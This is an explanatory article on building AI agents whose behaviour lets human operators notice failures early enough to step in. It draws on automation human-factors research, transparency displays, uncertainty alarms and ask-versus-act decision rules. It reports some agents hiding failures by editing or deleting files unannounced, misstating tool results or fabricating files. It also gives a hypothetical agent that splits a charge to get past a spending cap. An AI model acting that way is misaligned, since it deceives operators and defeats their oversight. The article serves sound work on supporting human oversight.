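# Designing AI agents whose behavior lets operators notice trouble in time to intervene

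## Why it is hard to notice that an agent is failing

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step and takes actions such as running code, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. Its operator, or supervisor, is the person responsible for watching it and for stopping or correcting it. In most current products, this is the user who set the task. Operators can prevent harm only if they notice in time that something has gone wrong, and agents often go wrong while appearing to work well. An agent has high legibility for intervention if its behavior lets an operator tell failing runs from ones that are going well early enough to act. Engineers and psychologists studied the same problem in power plants and cockpits long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

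### What the operator can see and do

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Suppose a user asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads the amount and vendor from each photo, picks a category, and submits the expense to the company's system. If the system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether it should look up the expense policy.

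Engineers call the software around the model the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the scaffold through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its state and produces effects outside itself. The harness also contains the operator's controls. An operator can allow some kinds of action, block others, and require approval for the rest. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the operator can also ask for a plan preview (a statement of the intended steps) and edit it before the agent acts. While the agent is running, the operator can read its trace (the record of its steps, stated reasons and results) and interrupt at any point.

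Operators have a good deal of control in principle, but it is hard to use in practice. The trace mixes reasoning, tool calls, revised plans and messages between components, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it arrives faster than anyone can properly review it. Some agents now hand parts of a job to subagents that work in parallel, so there is no single thread to follow. Mitchell and colleagues also discuss "approval fatigue", in which people who get frequent approval requests keep clicking yes and stop looking closely at what they are approving.

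### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem in chemical plants and aircraft, observes that designers automate what they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then monitor whether the automatic system is working correctly and, if it is not, take over or call someone more experienced. Both jobs require skills that people maintain by doing the work the machine now does.

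Operators who only supervise an automated process may be poorly prepared to take over when it fails. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. Without practice, the experienced operator gradually becomes more like the novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades with disuse, and people who have only ever supervised may never have acquired it. Bainbridge worried that the automated systems of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators. Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now, and manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. A supervisor who has just been summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time, and probably faces an unusual situation that demands more skill than average.

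Bainbridge thought it was in one sense impossible for a person to monitor an automatic control system. Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Asking operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Besides, engineers install automatic control because it can make decisions faster, and using more variables, than a person can. The person cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

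Manual skills mostly don't matter for supervising language-model agents, but the rest of this seems to apply. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," because the more someone supervises agents, the less practice they get in the judgment that supervision needs. They cite programmers who become distant from the code they must review and then struggle to fix even simple faults in it. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize while a plan is already unfolding. The reply is fair, but their position paper relies partly on self-reports and early studies, and it does not establish how fast the supervisors of agents lose skill.

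Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something needs correcting. That may well be right, but a count of interruptions includes only the trouble that people noticed, so it cannot show how many failures they missed.

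### Out of the loop

An operator who has lost track of what an automated system is doing is "out of the loop". In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) explain that such an operator may take longer to detect a failure or miss it entirely, and may then have trouble deciding whether to intervene and what to do. A loss of situation awareness underlies these problems. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. One accident they review is the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 in clear weather. The crew concentrated on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

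Even short periods of idleness can slow people down. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), twelve young adults watched a simplified cockpit display for about 90 minutes. Whenever the autopilot made a significant change to speed, altitude, heading or flaps, they had to judge whether the change followed a set rule. The gap between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds, and people reacted more slowly after the longer gaps. The sample was small, but agents can make operators wait much longer than 92 seconds.

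Complacency is one of two habits that help push operators out of the loop. It is an uncritical reliance on a system that leads people to check it too little. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which participants in a flight simulation caught over 70% of engine faults when they monitored the engines themselves. When automation monitored the engines and participants had to steer and manage fuel at the same time, they caught substantially fewer of the faults that the automation missed. The drop did not appear when supervising the automation was their only job. Complacency therefore seems to depend on where attention goes, which is a problem for supervising agents because people delegate tasks largely so they can do something else.

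The second habit is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It produces errors of omission, where the operator does nothing because the aid raised no alert, and errors of commission, where the operator follows wrong advice. Mitchell and colleagues report that some experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training for overseers, along with breaks, rotations and planted errors, but this evidence suggests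 that training would be the least effective of these measures.

Mica Endsley, who did much of the founding work on situation awareness, drew these findings together as the "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). The more automated a system is, and the more reliable its automation, the less likely its human supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. This is partly because people who watch a system succeed thousands of times reasonably stop expecting it to fail.

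Despite the conundrum, a better agent isn't necessarily more dangerous. In an invented example, an agent fails in 100 of 1,000 runs and its operator catches 80 of those failures, so 20 get through. A better agent fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, and its more relaxed operator catches 3, so 7 get through. Fewer failures get through, although the operator now misses 70% of them instead of 20%. But if people respond to the better record by handing over work in which each failure does three times as much harm, the 7 missed failures do slightly more harm than the original 20.

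Operators also cannot reliably tell when their attention has drifted. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between people's own ratings of their awareness and objective measures of it. It also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed the autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported growing more complacent.

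### Silent and visible failures

A visible failure produces a sign, such as an error message or a failed test, while a silent failure produces none, so the operator must discover it unprompted. In the expenses example, the rejected hotel charge is a visible failure. If the agent misreads 84 euros as 48 and the system accepts the claim, the failure is silent, because the screen looks exactly as it would after a success.

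Bainbridge noted that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a developing fault by correcting for it, which keeps the readings steady until the trend is beyond control. She advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously" instead of degrading gracefully. Language-model agents are designed to do nearly the opposite. When a step fails, a capable agent tries another route, which is often what the user wants. But suppose an agent filing an expense report gets a hotel charge past the spending cap by splitting it into two smaller claims. The operator then sees a completed report instead of an error message.

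Failures are even harder to notice when an agent's reports are misleading. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that delete or edit files without saying so, misstate what a tool returned, or conceal a failure by fabricating a file or substituting another source for one they could not reach. An operator who reads only the agent's summary of such a run sees no sign of the problem, and would have to compare the summary with the log of the agent's actions to find it.

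### The time budget

Even a visible failure helps only if there is time left. The intervention window runs from the start of an error to the moment when its harm can no longer be prevented. Four delays must fit inside it:

time until a signal appears + time to notice it + time to diagnose + time to act ≤ intervention window

Suppose an agent makes an error at minute 0 that becomes irreversible at minute 12. A flag appears on the operator's screen at minute 3. The operator checks the screen every 10 minutes, and needs 3 minutes to work out what is wrong and 1 minute to stop the agent and undo the damage. The operator must therefore see the flag by minute 8, within 5 minutes of its appearance. The error is equally likely to begin at any point between checks, so half the time the next check comes more than 5 minutes after the flag appears, which is too late to undo the damage.

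Averages hide this. The average wait is 5 minutes, and 3 + 5 + 3 + 1 comes to exactly 12, which might pass for a workable design. Changing one delay at a time shows where the slack is:

| Change | Latest useful wait after the flag | Share of cases too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes | 50% |
| Diagnosis takes 1 minute instead of 3 | 7 minutes | 30% |
| Flag appears at minute 0 | 8 minutes | 20% |
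| Operator looks every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 0% |

A sound that reached the operator immediately would also let them intervene in time, with 5 minutes to spare, as long as they still respond to sounds. A silent failure raises no flag, so checking more often helps only if the operator examines the work closely enough to find the error.

The time available to intervene varies widely. Bainbridge distinguished processes that can be left for several minutes while a person works out what is happening from those that fail within seconds, which only a reliable automatic response can handle. Agents fall into both groups. Anthropic found that in late 2025 and early 2026, half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose in about three months from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its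 public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the irreversible ones were spread evenly, a long run of 100 actions would still contain at least one slightly more than half the time. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, where operators would encounter them far more often than the average suggests.

### Telling bad runs from good ones

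Catching every failure is easy for an operator who stops every run, but then the agent is of no use. Any measure of noticing has to count what happens on the good runs too, and signal detection theory supplies the standard terms:

| | Operator says "bad" | Operator says "good" |
|---|---|---|
| The run is failing | Hit | Miss |
| The run is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of failing runs that the operator calls bad, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that the operator calls bad. Sensitivity is how well the operator tells the two kinds of run apart. Its usual measure is written d′ ("d-prime"):

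d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. An operator with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2. An operator who flags the same proportion of failing runs and sound runs has a d′ of 0, no matter how many failures they catch.

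Bias is separate from sensitivity and describes how readily a person says "bad", whether the run is good or bad. If the same operator grows reluctant to interrupt, and falls to 50% hits and 2% false alarms, d′ is still about 2. That operator can tell the runs apart as well as before but wants more evidence before speaking up, so a clearer display may not fix the problem. An operator who has stopped reading the trace has lost sensitivity, and urging that person to interrupt more would mainly add false alarms. Neither measure accounts for how long the operator takes to respond, so in the example above, a correct "bad" at minute 9 counts as a hit even though it prevents no more harm than a miss.

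There are four approaches to this problem. The first is to show operators the agent's plans, reasons and forecasts. The second is to have the agent tell operators when it is unsure or off course. The third is to make the agent's behavior itself easy to read, through its pace and the order of its steps. The fourth is to design systems whose safety doesn't depend on a person noticing. Proponents of these approaches disagree about whether showing operators more information helps them catch errors, whether agents can tell when they are going wrong, whether operators will notice in time, and whether training makes failures easier to spot or only makes the output more convincing.

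## The first view: show the operator the agent's plans, reasons and forecasts

Transparency means showing the operator what an agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Its supporters think operators miss failures largely because they cannot see what the agent is trying to do. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) describes a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering is unremarkable if the operator knows the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but it suggests a fault if the operator knows the robot is trying to return to base.

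Operators can also see an agent's intentions before its results. An operator who waits for results cannot react until the error has begun to do damage, but one who reads that the agent is about to delete a folder of backups can object while the backups still exist. Displaying intentions can move the first signal in the time budget to the start of the error or earlier. It can also shorten diagnosis, because the operator already knows what the agent was attempting. It does not add an alert for silent failures, but it gives an operator who is watching something to compare the agent's actions with.

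Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that people are too quick to blame "human error" when a person and a machine fail together, and that many such pairs work only because the person makes up for a machine that communicates badly. They set two requirements for a better machine partner. Observability means that users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability means that users can redirect it fluently when they see a need to. Operators need good displays to know when to intervene and good controls to do so.

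"Transparent" has another meaning that is nearly the opposite. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, distinguish "seeing through" a machine from "seeing into" it. Operators see through a remote-controlled robot when fast controls and an immersive display make it feel as though nothing stands between them and the distant scene. They see into it when the display draws their attention to what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. Operators need this second kind of transparency to supervise an agent. A shopping agent that hides its work and returns only the finished order may be pleasant to use but very hard to supervise.

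### The SAT model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) turned the general idea into a specification of what a display should contain. Their report for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, concerns people who supervise robots and unmanned vehicles. It defines transparency as how well the interface helps an operator comprehend an agent's "intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process". By this definition, an agent is opaque if the operator cannot see its plan, however good the plan is.

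The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model takes its three levels from Endsley's levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. Endsley used them to describe what operators need to know about the whole situation, whereas SAT uses them to describe what the interface should show operators about the agent.

Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, including its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. On a display for controlling vehicles, a map might show the proposed route as a dashed line that turns solid once the operator confirms it.

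Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Suppose an agent sends a distant vehicle to a target when another is closer, which looks like a mistake. Chen and colleagues describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell in which larger icons mark the vehicles that can arrive soonest and an icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. The operator can see at a glance that the closest vehicle lacks the right equipment, and so has no reason to interrupt a sound plan. Level 2 can also show where the agent lacks information. The display for a robot that accompanies foot soldiers uses an icon to mark places where the robot needs more data on signal strength.

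Level 3 covers the consequences the agent predicts, the likelihood of success or failure, and how uncertain those predictions are. For instance, wide margins around a vehicle's projected path could show that the agent is unsure how closely it will keep to the route.

Uncertainty is difficult to display well, partly because people misread probabilities close to 0 or 1. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it cuts failures from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues suggest considering ranges instead of single numbers, and they favor graphics for comparing levels of uncertainty. They also advise presenting military outcomes as chances of success, because people take bigger risks when thinking about losses. That may help operators choose between plans, but "fails one time in 20" seems more useful than "95% likely to succeed" to a supervisor trying to notice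 failures.

In Endsley's model, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but an interface can provide the SAT levels separately. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, not the reasoning. If so, language-model agents may serve hurried operators poorly, because they tend to produce a lot of reasoning and few forecasts.

Chen and colleagues want transparency to help operators accept an agent's correct proposals and override its wrong ones, which in signal detection terms means greater sensitivity. A display that only made operators more willing to approve everything would change their bias instead. Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to make people trust agents more, since an operator who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They also acknowledge that every addition to the display gives the operator more to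 read, and they suggest reducing this load by having the system calculate the projections and by combining related information in one graphic.

### Lyons's model

Lyons covers much of the same ground but divides it differently. Four of Lyons's "models" describe what a robot should convey about itself and its surroundings:

- The intentional model covers why designers built the robot and how it behaves toward people in general, including whether it might ever override a human instruction.
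- The task model covers its current goal, its progress, its capabilities and its errors.
- The analytical model covers the principles by which it reaches decisions.
- The environment model covers conditions such as terrain, weather and time limits.

The analytical model explains why it can help to show operators an agent's reasons even when the agent has reasoned well. In Lyons's example, a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. Someone has compromised the sensors, and the robot has no information about it. An operator who knows about the compromise can take over the navigation, but will see the need to only if they also know that the robot relies on those sensors.

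Two further models concern the people involved. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model covers the robot's awareness of whether its operator is overloaded, tired or distressed. The SAT model has no equivalent of either, and omitting the division of labor seems important. If a user assumes an agent has checked a date, and the agent leaves that check to the user, both can do their part correctly and still end up with the wrong date. Lyons, however, has no separate category for forecasts, which make up a whole level of SAT.

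Lyons also expects training to help. Operators can learn a robot's purpose and methods of analysis before they start, which leaves more room on the display for information that changes from minute to minute. Researchers have based experiments on SAT far more often than on Lyons's model. Of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, eight used SAT and one used Lyons's.

### Plans and traces in language-model agents

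The idea carries over easily to language-model agents because they already produce plans and reasons in words. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) lists what current systems typically show operators, which may include an overview of the planned steps, a description of each action and the motive for it, summaries of groups of actions, links to sources, and screenshots of the browser. Some products also let the user change the plan. GitHub Copilot Workspace, a programming tool, and Cocoa, a research assistant, both did so before the system described next.

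Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (*Magentic-UI*, 2025) built Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, to study how people and agents can work together. It can browse the web, run code and work with files. Its lead component, the Orchestrator, writes a plan and assigns each step to a more specialized agent, such as one that controls a web browser.

The first stage is co-planning. If a request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question. It then displays a plan as a list of steps in plain language, and the user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message, or have the system generate a new plan. Nothing runs until the user accepts. Writing the plan as a computer program would have been more flexible, but Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary sentences because users can understand them more easily. In one of their examples, an agent plans to look on Amazon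 for a laptop charger, but the user knows that only the manufacturer's site officially sells it. The request was clear and the plan was reasonable, but the user can still correct it in a few seconds, before the agent spends minutes or hours on the wrong approach.

Once work begins, the user and the agent share the task, an arrangement Mozannar and colleagues call co-tasking. One side of the screen lists the agent's actions under the plan step they belong to, and the other shows the live browser, where an animation previews each action. The user can pause the agent at any point, take over the browser, and hand it back. The agent can also ask the user for help, but it is instructed to try the other agents first. If the plan stops working, the Orchestrator writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. After the task ends, the user can check the answer by going back through the steps or asking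 follow-up questions.

The third mechanism, action approval, covers steps the user may not be able to undo. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and lets the agent go ahead with one that never is, such as scrolling a page. Clicking a button might be irreversible, because it could open a menu or pay for an order, so a separate language model judges whether the user needs to approve.

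Magentic-UI provides a lot of level 1 SAT information through its plan and live browser view, some level 2 information through its descriptions of actions, and less level 3 information. Its progress bar counts completed steps but doesn't estimate how likely the remaining steps are to succeed. The browser view also comes close to "seeing through" the agent, since it lets the user look at the website directly instead of relying on the agent's description.

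### An agent buys museum tickets

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mention three things that can go wrong when an agent buys museum tickets. It may use a third-party seller when the user would prefer the museum's own site, it may choose the wrong day, or the museum may be closed on the day the user picked. The details below are invented to show how each SAT level could expose one of these problems.

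On Wednesday the 10th, a user asks an agent to buy two tickets to the city museum for "next Friday", meaning the 19th. The agent takes the phrase to mean the 12th. The museum's site requires an account, so the agent turns to a reseller. The museum is closed on the 19th for a private event, which the reseller's calendar doesn't show.

| SAT level | What the display shows | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
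| 1. Goal and actions | Buy two adult tickets for Friday the 12th, then pay by card | Wrong day |
| 2. Reasoning | The museum's site needs an account, so the agent is using another seller at a higher price | Wrong source |
| 3. Projected outcome | Entry at 2 p.m. on Friday the 19th (after the user corrects the date); opening hours for that day unconfirmed | Closed museum |

The user can spot the wrong day in the plan, before the agent opens any page. The source is harder to judge from level 1 alone. The plan might name the seller's website, but many resellers have official-sounding names, and a user could easily mistake a reseller's site for the museum's. The stated reason shows that the seller is a different company. It also suggests that the user could fix the problem by taking over the browser and creating an account. Doing so would probably reveal the closure too, since the museum's own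 site is unlikely to sell tickets for a day when the museum is shut.

If the user accepts the reseller, noticing the problem depends on the forecast, which is useful only if the agent can identify what it hasn't checked. An agent that treats the reseller's calendar as proof that the museum is open would predict entry at 2 p.m. and report no doubts. The user would then have a confident forecast of a visit that cannot happen, which is arguably worse than no forecast.

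The user gets all these signals before payment. Without them, the user might learn the date from the confirmation email, the seller's name from a bank statement, and the closure only on arriving at the museum. If the tickets are nonrefundable, it is then too late to intervene.

A correct plan can still go wrong in execution. Suppose the user has changed the date to the 19th, but the agent clicks on the 18th by mistake. The plan preview won't reveal the error, because the plan is right. The agent's description of its action may not help either, since an agent that hasn't detected its mistake will report the 19th. A screenshot of the basket would show the real date. A request to approve the payment gives the user a last chance to notice the mistake if it includes the date, seller and price. A request only for permission to click "Pay" would be much less useful.

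### What the view predicts, and the attention it needs

If this view is right, operators who can see an agent's plans, reasons and forecasts should stop more failing runs without stopping more sound ones. They should also stop the failing runs earlier, often before any harm has occurred. The benefit should be largest when the agent has misunderstood the request or when the operator knows something the agent doesn't, as in the charger example. It should be smallest when the agent's plan, reasons and forecast all rest on the same false belief, because the display then shows no inconsistency. The early evidence is encouraging but mixed. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reported consistent improvements across studies, while van de Merwe and colleagues found a positive trend that varied with the task and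 the display.

The view also assumes that the reasons on the display are the ones that drive the agent's behavior, which is uncertain for language models. And it assumes that the operator is looking at the display, knows the task well enough to recognize a bad step, and has time to think about it before the agent moves on. Chen and colleagues had in mind operators whose job was to supervise machines. But in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the twelve participants said they would like to leave the agent running while they worked on other tasks and review the results later, largely because the agent was slow.

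Magentic-UI allows for this by letting users run several tasks at once and marking the ones that need their input. Mozannar and colleagues consider such multitasking one of the keys to getting value from agents, but they recognize that it is limited mainly by people's ability to oversee all the agents. Four agents can be too many. If each agent takes a step every 20 seconds, and each step takes 6 seconds to read and judge, three agents occupy 54 seconds of every minute. A fourth brings the total to 72 seconds, so the operator falls behind.

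One way to reduce the operator's load is to have the operator and agent agree on a plan before the task starts. Mozannar and colleagues hope this will let users monitor the agent less closely while it works. This is a sensible use of limited attention and should catch many misunderstandings, but it doesn't protect against errors that first appear during execution. Another way is to summarize what the agent has done. Magentic-UI collapses the actions under each completed step so that they don't overwhelm the screen. The operator has much less to read, but an error such as a click on the wrong date may be among the hidden actions.

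## The second view: have the agent speak up when it is unsure or off course

Collapsing the details saves reading time, but the operator still has to keep looking at the screen. Supporters of the second view would have the agent work quietly and speak up only when an error is likely enough, and serious enough, to be worth someone's time. Four agents that each take a step every 20 seconds produce 720 steps an hour. If they flag 1% of those steps, the operator has about seven an hour to examine properly.

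The case for signaling by exception is that operators' attention is scarce, and a flag can reach them while they are busy with something else. The agent may also have evidence that would take an operator a long time to find in the trace, such as how close it came to choosing a different action or how many times it has retried the same command.

That evidence often arrives early. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repair tasks and blocked some of the work, for instance by making the source folder read-only so that only a person with higher privileges could restore access. Each run was limited to 80 steps. In 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, the agent's own tool results were enough to show that it was stuck, typically after seven or eight steps. A third of the runs that needed help still continued to the 80-step limit.

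### What an agent can be unsure about

An agent can have doubts about the task, the world or its own competence. When it buys museum tickets, it may be unsure which day the user means by "next Friday", whether the museum is open that day, or whether it can use the site's date picker correctly. Each doubt needs a different remedy. Only the user can say which Friday they meant, but the agent can look up the opening hours itself. If it often clicks the wrong date, someone else should do or check that step, because neither asking the user nor searching will help.

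*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes clarification, in which the agent asks for information and stays in control, from deferral, in which it hands the decision to someone else. The best rule for deferral considers both how uncertain the agent is and how well the other person would handle the case, since that person may be no better at it. For example, a user who has never read a lease can't do much to resolve an agent's doubts about a clause in one.

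*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separates these doubts in a control layer between an agent and its tools. The layer responds to an ambiguous request with a question and to stale evidence with a new check, and it separately estimates the chance that the action is wrong. If an agent reports only "70% confident", the operator has to guess which remedy would help.

An agent can also resolve some doubts about its task by searching existing records. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) considers an agent that lacks a specification for a purchase and could either search old orders or ask the manager. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer, so the chance falls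 to 21% after one failure and 14% after two. At some point the agent should stop searching and ask the manager.

### Ways of speaking up

The simplest signal is a statement of confidence, in words ("fairly sure") or as a number ("85%"). Words are easy to read, but people interpret them differently, and they are harder than numbers to check against results. Neither form alerts an operator who is looking elsewhere, so an agent that needs attention must also raise an alarm.

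A yes-or-no alarm needs a threshold. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong. With a low threshold, the alarm catches 18 errors but also goes off on 98 correct actions, so only about one alarm in six is real. With a high threshold, it raises only 10 false alarms and half of its alarms are real, but it catches 10 errors and misses the other 10.

A graded alarm, which human-factors researchers call a likelihood alarm, uses both thresholds. In this example, it would mark 20 actions as probable errors and another 96 as possible errors, of which eight are real. The operator can check the first group immediately and the second when there is time. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms on people monitoring a numerical display while doing a tracking task. The alarms could improve how people divided their attention without necessarily adding to their workload.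 More grades are not obviously better, though. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) compared four-stage alarms with simpler ones and raised the possibility that users would respond to the two low stages in the same way.

An anomaly flag reports a departure from the normal pattern, whether or not the agent has any doubts. *SAFE* (2025) describes one for robots controlled by a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A detector converts the run so far into a failure score, and when the score crosses a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over. *FailureSpot* (2026) varies the threshold over the course of the task, using scores from successful runs, because the score rises and falls even when nothing is wrong. Such flags can catch trouble that the agent would never report, but only if the failure looks unusual. For example, if an agent misreads 84 euros as 48, the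 resulting expense claim still looks normal.

When an agent requests help, it waits for the operator to decide something before it continues. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a separate model reviews each proposed action and either allows it, refers it to a person, or refuses it. The model refers actions to a person for several reasons, such as when a detail that matters for safety is missing, when it is unclear whether the action is authorized, or when the effects would be irreversible and high-impact.

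A stuck agent should stop working, and some models are much more likely to do so if they have a tool for it. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues added a tool that ends the run and files a ticket for a person, the share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. One model hardly ever used the tool, and others sometimes gave up on tasks they would have completed on a retry. Nearly all the tickets identified the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and checks. An operator who receives an incomplete ticket learns of the problem early but must use some of the extra time to work out what the agent has already done.

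### Calibration

Stated confidence is useful only if it bears some relation to how often the agent is right. An agent is well calibrated if, among the actions to which it assigns 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the actions into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

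ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of actions in group b and N is the total. The numbers below are invented:

| Stated confidence | Actions | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 90% | 5 points | 3 points |
| 80% | 30 | 60% | 20 points | 6 points |
| 60% | 10 | 50% | 10 points | 1 point |
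| All | 100 | 77% | | 10 points |

The ECE is 10 percentage points, and most of it comes from the middle row. An operator who let the 30 actions in that row through would expect 6 errors and get 12.

A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful for finding errors. The agent in the table is right 77% of the time. If it reported "77%" for every action, its ECE would be zero, but the reports would have no sensitivity in the signal detection sense, so the operator couldn't use them to decide which actions to check.

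A simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows how different the two qualities are. They adjusted raw risk scores to match observed failure rates, which cut ECE by 94.5%. The Brier score, the average squared difference between each stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), fell by only 9.3%. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also penalizes estimates that fail to separate good actions from bad ones. The adjustment could do little to improve that separation because it didn't reverse the order in which the scores ranked the actions.

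### When an interruption is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the next action is wrong, L the loss if the error goes through, f the chance that the operator fixes the error when asked, and c the cost of interrupting. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the operator pays c every time, and an error still gets through with probability p(1 − f). Asking is therefore better when

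c + p(1 − f)L < pL

which simplifies to

p × f × L > c

The agent should ask when p exceeds c / (f × L). Suppose a wrong action costs 200 minutes to repair, an interruption costs 2 minutes, and the operator fixes half of the errors. The threshold is 2 / (0.5 × 200), or 2%, so the agent should ask even when it is 97% sure. Changing one number at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Situation | Loss | Cost of asking | Fix rate | Ask when p is above |
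|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 min | 2 min | 50% | 2% |
| Action is easy to undo | 20 min | 2 min | 50% | 20% |
| Operator is deep in other work | 200 min | 10 min | 50% | 10% |
| Operator approves nearly everything | 200 min | 2 min | 5% | 20% |

No single confidence threshold suits all four. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common fixed rule in which the agent escalates if its chance of success is below a set level, if the action is irreversible, or if the action would exceed a spending limit. This rule is easy to audit and doesn't require anyone to estimate losses. But it interrupts the operator over a thank-you email, because sending one is irreversible, and it may let through a reversible change that would take a day to undo.

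Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, developed an early version of the asking rule for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, whichever had the highest expected value. This rule produces two probability thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. For example, if a right decision to act or wait is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.9 when the user wants the meeting and 0.8 when they don't, the program should do nothing below 18%, ask between 18% and 89%, and act above 89%. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the probability needed to justify acting. LookOut also waited to make an offer until the user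 had probably finished reading the message.

The fix rate depends on what the agent asks. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent list what the user might want, assign a probability to each possibility, and simulate the answers to a question. The agent then estimates how much the answer would improve its final choice, and asks only if the gain outweighs the burden of asking. Suppose a user has a 60% chance of wanting a morning flight and a 40% chance of wanting an evening one. The right booking is worth 100 points and the wrong one nothing. Booking now is worth 60 points on average and asking first is worth 100, so the question is worth 40. If only the morning flight has seats left and the user must travel that day, the agent is just as unsure what the user would prefer, but the question is worth nothing because the answer wouldn't change the booking.

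Some other methods, including *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), score a question by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. Dong and colleagues object that measuring information alone leaves out the stakes. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping. But the method takes its probabilities from the language model itself, so it won't prompt an agent to ask when the agent is confidently wrong about what the user wants.

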